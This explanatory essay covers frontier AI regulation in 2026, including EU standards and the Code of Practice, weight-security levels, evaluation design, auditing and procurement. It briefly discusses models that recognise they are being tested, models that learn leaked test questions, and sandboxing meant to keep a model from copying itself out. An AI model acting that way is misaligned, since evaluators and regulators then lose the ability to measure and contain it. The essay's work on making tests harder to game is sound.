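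There are no fines at the federal level. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), on 29 September 2026 President Trump published an agreement signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment through internal controls, have outsiders assess those controls, and have an independent board committee review progress. The agreement leaves room for later federal legislation (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

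In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a path to self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The outside audits it calls for go beyond what California or New York requires, and a company that has publicly promised them would find it embarrassing to refuse. But the White House announced no way to enforce the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding". If an auditor finds that a company's controls don't work, the board committee will be told, and the company will decide what to do.

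## Combining outcomes with methods and making tests harder to game

California and New York let each frontier developer decide how much to promise in its safety plan. Legislators who want to require more can combine outcomes with methods. The most common approach is to set a binding outcome and list a way to meet it, while letting firms use another method that works as well. The rewritten American rules for small aircraft do this, as does much of European product law, including the EU's AI Act.

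### From a broad duty to a published standard

Many of the AI Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Article 15, for example, requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. By Hemenway's criteria, this names qualities but gives no number or test for them, and the EU relies on technical standards to provide the detail.

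The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how a standard gains legal effect. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two bodies that write Europe-wide standards, to draft the standard. A committee of experts from industry, universities and civil society writes it. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Any system that meets a cited standard has a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities have to prove that it breaks the law. A provider can ignore the standard, but it must then show in another way that its system complies with the law.

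The presumption matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a recruitment tool meets every clause of a standard but seems to reject too many older applicants. If nobody can establish whether it discriminates, the presumption means the provider wins.

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, attribute part of the difficulty to AI itself, because a system's answers can vary by chance, its behaviour depends on its data, and evaluation methods are immature. The work ran late, and in October 2025 CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) described an exceptional measure to save time. If a draft does well enough in the consultation of national members, the two bodies skip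 the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. Unless the Commission catches the faults raised in those comments, firms could end up relying on a flawed standard.

One of the first standards to arrive was EN 18286, which Digital Policy Alert records as adopted in July 2026 and in force from October. According to EVS, Estonia's standards body, it gives companies a clearer way to meet Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The standard therefore covers how a company runs itself rather than how often its product makes mistakes. It gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it.

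### What applies now and what the EU postponed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed several dates originally set in Article 113 of the *EU AI Act*.

| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
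| Fines for breaking those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Steptoe stresses that the Omnibus did not suspend the bans or the duties on general-purpose models.

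EU legislators said they postponed the high-risk duties mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. Providers could legally have shown compliance without the standards, but few companies can work out for themselves what an "appropriate" level of robustness is. When companies cannot define the required outcome themselves, they need the listed method in practice, even if it is legally optional. In this case, the binding outcome requirement was postponed partly because the method was late.

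The Omnibus also added a ban that combines outcome and method differently. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not sell AI systems in the EU that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system isn't meant for this, its provider breaks the ban only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union lists possible safeguards, including refusal training and output filters. To count as adequate, they must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, so having a filter that doesn't work is not a defence.

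### A code of practice for the most capable models

The standards now in preparation cover high-risk systems, not frontier models. Article 55 of the act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, observe that the act gives little guidance on what these evaluations should involve, leaving developers to decide.

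To fill the gap, the Commission appointed independent experts, who led the writing of the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs describe the code as "a way of complying". It is weaker than a cited standard because it gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

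The chapter treats security and safety differently. It pairs each security objective with a measure. For example, a developer encrypts a model's weights with at least 256-bit security to stop outsiders from reading them in storage or transit, and runs the model in a sandbox to make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in a report to the EU's AI Office before the model goes on sale.

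For safety, Samwald and colleagues gave only examples, such as filtering training data, monitoring outputs and releasing a model in stages. The developer can choose any mix that is "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". This split seems right because engineers understand encryption much better than they understand any technique for training a model to refuse.

The code also has a clause similar to the one that New York dropped, which allows a signatory to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. The company still writes the criteria for acceptable risk, but for the main catastrophic risks it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable.

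### Naming the attacker

No developer can promise that nobody will steal its model, so a security requirement has to specify which attackers the developer must be able to stop. In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels this way.

| Level | Attacker to resist | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Days of work and up to $1,000 |
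| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years and up to $1 billion |

For each level, the RAND researchers then listed measures they thought would probably be enough, such as keeping the weights on a few closely controlled systems and limiting who can access them. They judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach the fifth level.

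Samwald and colleagues borrowed the approach. Each signatory must name the attackers it means to stop, including an outside group that closely resembles RAND's third level. This group has about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack tools, but no existing access. Signatories must also guard against insiders, which the code defines to include AI models. A developer is exempt if its model is less capable than one that anybody can already download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

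A regulator could test the outcome directly by hiring ten professionals for several months to attempt a theft. Each attempt might cost $1 million, and one failed attempt would be weak evidence that the next gang would fail too. The listed measures partly make up for that uncertainty, but they will go out of date faster than the outcome requirement. Ten professionals with the AI tools of late 2026 can do far more than the same ten could in 2024, so the requirement to stop them has become stricter without anyone amending it, and a developer that only installed everything on the 2024 list would have fallen behind.

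### Hidden questions and measurement in use

Keeping test questions secret is the most direct defence against developers training a model on them. MLCommons, an industry consortium, launched the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024 with more than 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. It set aside about half for practice and kept the rest secret. To earn the top grade, a model must give unsafe responses less than 0.1 percent of the time.

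Test questions become less secret each time evaluators use them, because evaluators usually send them to a model on the developer's own computers, where the developer can record them. If each test uses a random quarter of a question bank, a developer that keeps records will have seen about 68 percent of the bank after four tests. Under the code, signatories promise not to store or analyse outside evaluators' questions and answers without permission, but an evaluator can't easily tell whether they keep that promise.

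Replacing some of the questions each time makes a test harder to game and exposes cheating. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of 1,000 old dangerous questions but only 92 percent of 1,000 new ones of the same difficulty. Chance almost never produces a gap that large, so the model has probably learned the old questions. The main cost is writing new questions. At $50 each, replacing 12,000 would cost $600,000, and good questions about biological weapons require scarce experts and secure handling.

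Evaluators can prevent other kinds of gaming with little effort. China sets one refusal rate for questions a model should refuse and another for questions it should answer, so a model can't pass by refusing everything. The EU code requires developers to give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks, so a developer can't show only its best transcripts. These measures don't help if the model recognises that it is being tested, and neither does writing new questions, because they can look just as artificial as the old ones.

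Measuring behaviour in real use deals with that problem much better, as American regulators found when they started measuring diesel exhaust on the road. An auditor could sample a developer's real conversations every week and compare the failure rate with the rate in the official test. If the model does much worse in use, the test was misleading, whatever the reason. The code already requires monitoring after release, and lets developers use methods such as user reports and privacy-preserving logs.

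Sampling also has drawbacks. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, so auditors would need strict rules about what they can read. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 100,000 conversations contains only about 100 useful ones, unless software picks out likely cases first. Auditors can't sample conversations with a model that people run on their own machines. The evidence arrives only after release, which is too late if even one occurrence of a harm would be unacceptable.

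### When cheating pays

A company that cares only about money will cheat if

p × F < S

where p is the chance that someone catches it, F is the penalty and S is what it saves by cheating. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in 1968. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $50 million by skipping a month of safety tests, and has a 10 percent chance of being caught. The penalty has to exceed $500 million to make cheating a bad bet. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would deter only a developer that stood to save less than $100,000.

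EU fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If cheating had a 10 percent chance of being detected, that fine would deter cheating that saved less than €60 million.

Volkswagen's penalties and settlements in the United States came to about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 per car. If the cheating software had saved $1,000 per car, using it would have been profitable on average only if the chance of getting caught was below 3 percent. The company either thought detection was very unlikely or did not make this calculation.

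Doubling the chance of detection deters as well as doubling the fine in theory, and in practice it is usually better, because early detection also limits the harm and a fine can't usefully exceed what a company can pay. Random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers both make detection more likely. Large fines can reduce the chance of detection if they make companies afraid to investigate themselves, so a regulator might impose much smaller fines on developers that promptly report their own breaches.

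The condition applies only to deliberate cheating. A fine does little about bad behavior a model learned in training, except by making the company look harder for it.

### Who does the testing

The best evidence on outside testers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, each of which had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors put only 7 percent of plants over the limit for particles from their chimneys. The true figure was 59 percent. In an experiment with 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors to half of them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

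AI evaluation still mostly lacks these protections. The EU code requires independent outside evaluators for new models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. A developer who can't find any only has to allow for the extra uncertainty. This second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but a developer could exploit it by not searching hard.

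*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. It also calls for experiments with other ways to pay auditors. The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it considers the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Because AI systems change so often, the paper recommends that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold.

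Hadfield and Clark would have private bodies do more of the regulating. Under their "regulatory markets", a government sets the outcomes, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. For example, a regulator might build software that continuously samples a bank's transactions.

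This would bring in expertise and money that governments lack. But a company would rather hire an easy regulator than a good one, so everything depends on the government taking licences away from those that fail. It can do that if it can count fraudulent transactions. It can't judge a private regulator by the number of AI catastrophes, because a bad one could go for years without any. (The paper lists OpenAI among Hadfield's affiliations, and Clark works for Anthropic.)

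Some recent proposals borrow part of the idea. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in court. Ball's framework for private governance proposes a similar arrangement. Participation would be voluntary under both, whereas Hadfield and Clark would require it. Illinois will require yearly audits, but the auditors won't write their own rules.

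In late 2026, two developers gave outsiders much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had given six METR staff access like that of its employees, and compared them to the examiners that supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

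Resident assessors could notice things that tests don't detect, such as a team rerunning an evaluation until it passed. Losing the veto also matters, since Anthropic had one over METR's October review. But bank examiners work for a public authority that can restrict a bank's business, while these assessors stay because the companies allow it. A law could fix that by guaranteeing access and limiting how long companies can delay findings. Under the EU code, signatories already can't normally hold back some outside evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

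### What a buyer can require

A buyer can insist on a test without waiting for a law, as the Signal Corps did, and refuse to pay if the product fails. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, told US agencies to buy AI through performance-based contracts, test products before choosing one and keep monitoring them afterwards. A December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, added contract terms for language models based on the truth-seeking and ideological neutrality that President Trump had demanded in an executive order. The order tells agencies to make the seller pay the cost of removing a model if they cancel the contract because the model falls short. But the two sides could easily disagree about whether the seller owes this penalty, because "neutrality" has no numerical threshold or agreed test.

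A purchase with a narrower purpose is easier to specify. Suppose an agency spends $10 million on a system to sort benefit claims. It could test the system on 2,000 of its own past cases that the seller has never seen, then hold back $2 million for a year and pay it only if monthly samples of real decisions show errors in fewer than 2 percent. The contract should also treat every new version of the model as a new delivery that has to pass the test again. Otherwise, the seller could pass the test with one version and supply another.

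Withholding payment is simpler than imposing a fine, because the seller has to argue that it should be paid. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, with the strictest terms in fields such as health and defence. But buyers mostly protect themselves, so an agency that processes claims has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help strangers build weapons.

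### Oversight that loosens with experience

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the safeguards in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

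This fixed procedure also collects evidence about the outcome. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious mistake would show with 95 percent confidence that such mistakes affect fewer than 3 percent of patients, and 500 would lower the limit to 0.6 percent. A system that made a serious mistake with one patient in 100 would have a 37 percent chance of completing the first stage without one, but less than a 1 percent chance of completing both.

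A system could reach its 500th patient with a bad record, so a stronger version would loosen oversight only if reviewers had found no more than a stated number of mistakes. It would also restart the patient count after any major change to the software. This version would be a performance requirement with a prescribed method for each stage.

The design works for acne because a poor choice of cream usually does little harm, and a doctor can correct it once the patient notices. Developers can similarly release frontier models in stages, which the EU code lists among its examples. But 500 uneventful uses, or even 500,000, provide very little evidence about a disaster that might happen once in a billion uses.

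### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

A low minimum requirement can make things worse, even if it is otherwise well designed. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how, using a mathematical model in which a developer builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for a use such as healthcare. Each can pay to add safety and performance, and they share the revenue.

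In one of their examples, two firms split revenue equally, each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 1, and adding x units of safety costs a firm x². Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 units, because beyond that point more safety costs a firm more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.5.

Now a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4. The product is already at 0.5, but the rule causes its safety to fall to 0.4. The developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist will have to reach 0.4 alone in order to sell anything. The developer loses 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs. The specialist earns less than before but still does better than if it gave up.

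In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist reduces safety. A lower minimum has no effect, and a minimum of 0.6 raises safety to 0.6. A minimum that applies only to the developer never reduces safety. If the regulator requires both 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles, and each firm's total profit rises from 0.375 to 0.4375. Both firms gain because each is willing to invest more once it knows the other must too.

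Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum backfires whenever costs have this general quadratic form and both firms would have invested in both safety and performance anyway. Their proofs cover one developer and one specialist, with no competitors. They assume that customers pay for safety and that the specialist can only add to the developer's work, although adapting an AI model can also damage its safeguards. The analysis leaves out harm to outsiders, and Laufer cautions in Fast Company Middle East that it does not measure any existing law.

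The mechanism is still plausible, because a developer whose customers must do their own safety checks has less reason to do them itself. The Digital Omnibus postponed duties on high-risk systems, which often fall on companies that build on someone else's model, and left the duties on general-purpose developers in place. Regulating the developer first is the safer order in the theoretical model, but in that model the regulator can see exactly how safe each product is. A real regulator would have to set a minimum score, and a developer could meet it while cutting back on safety work the score doesn't measure.
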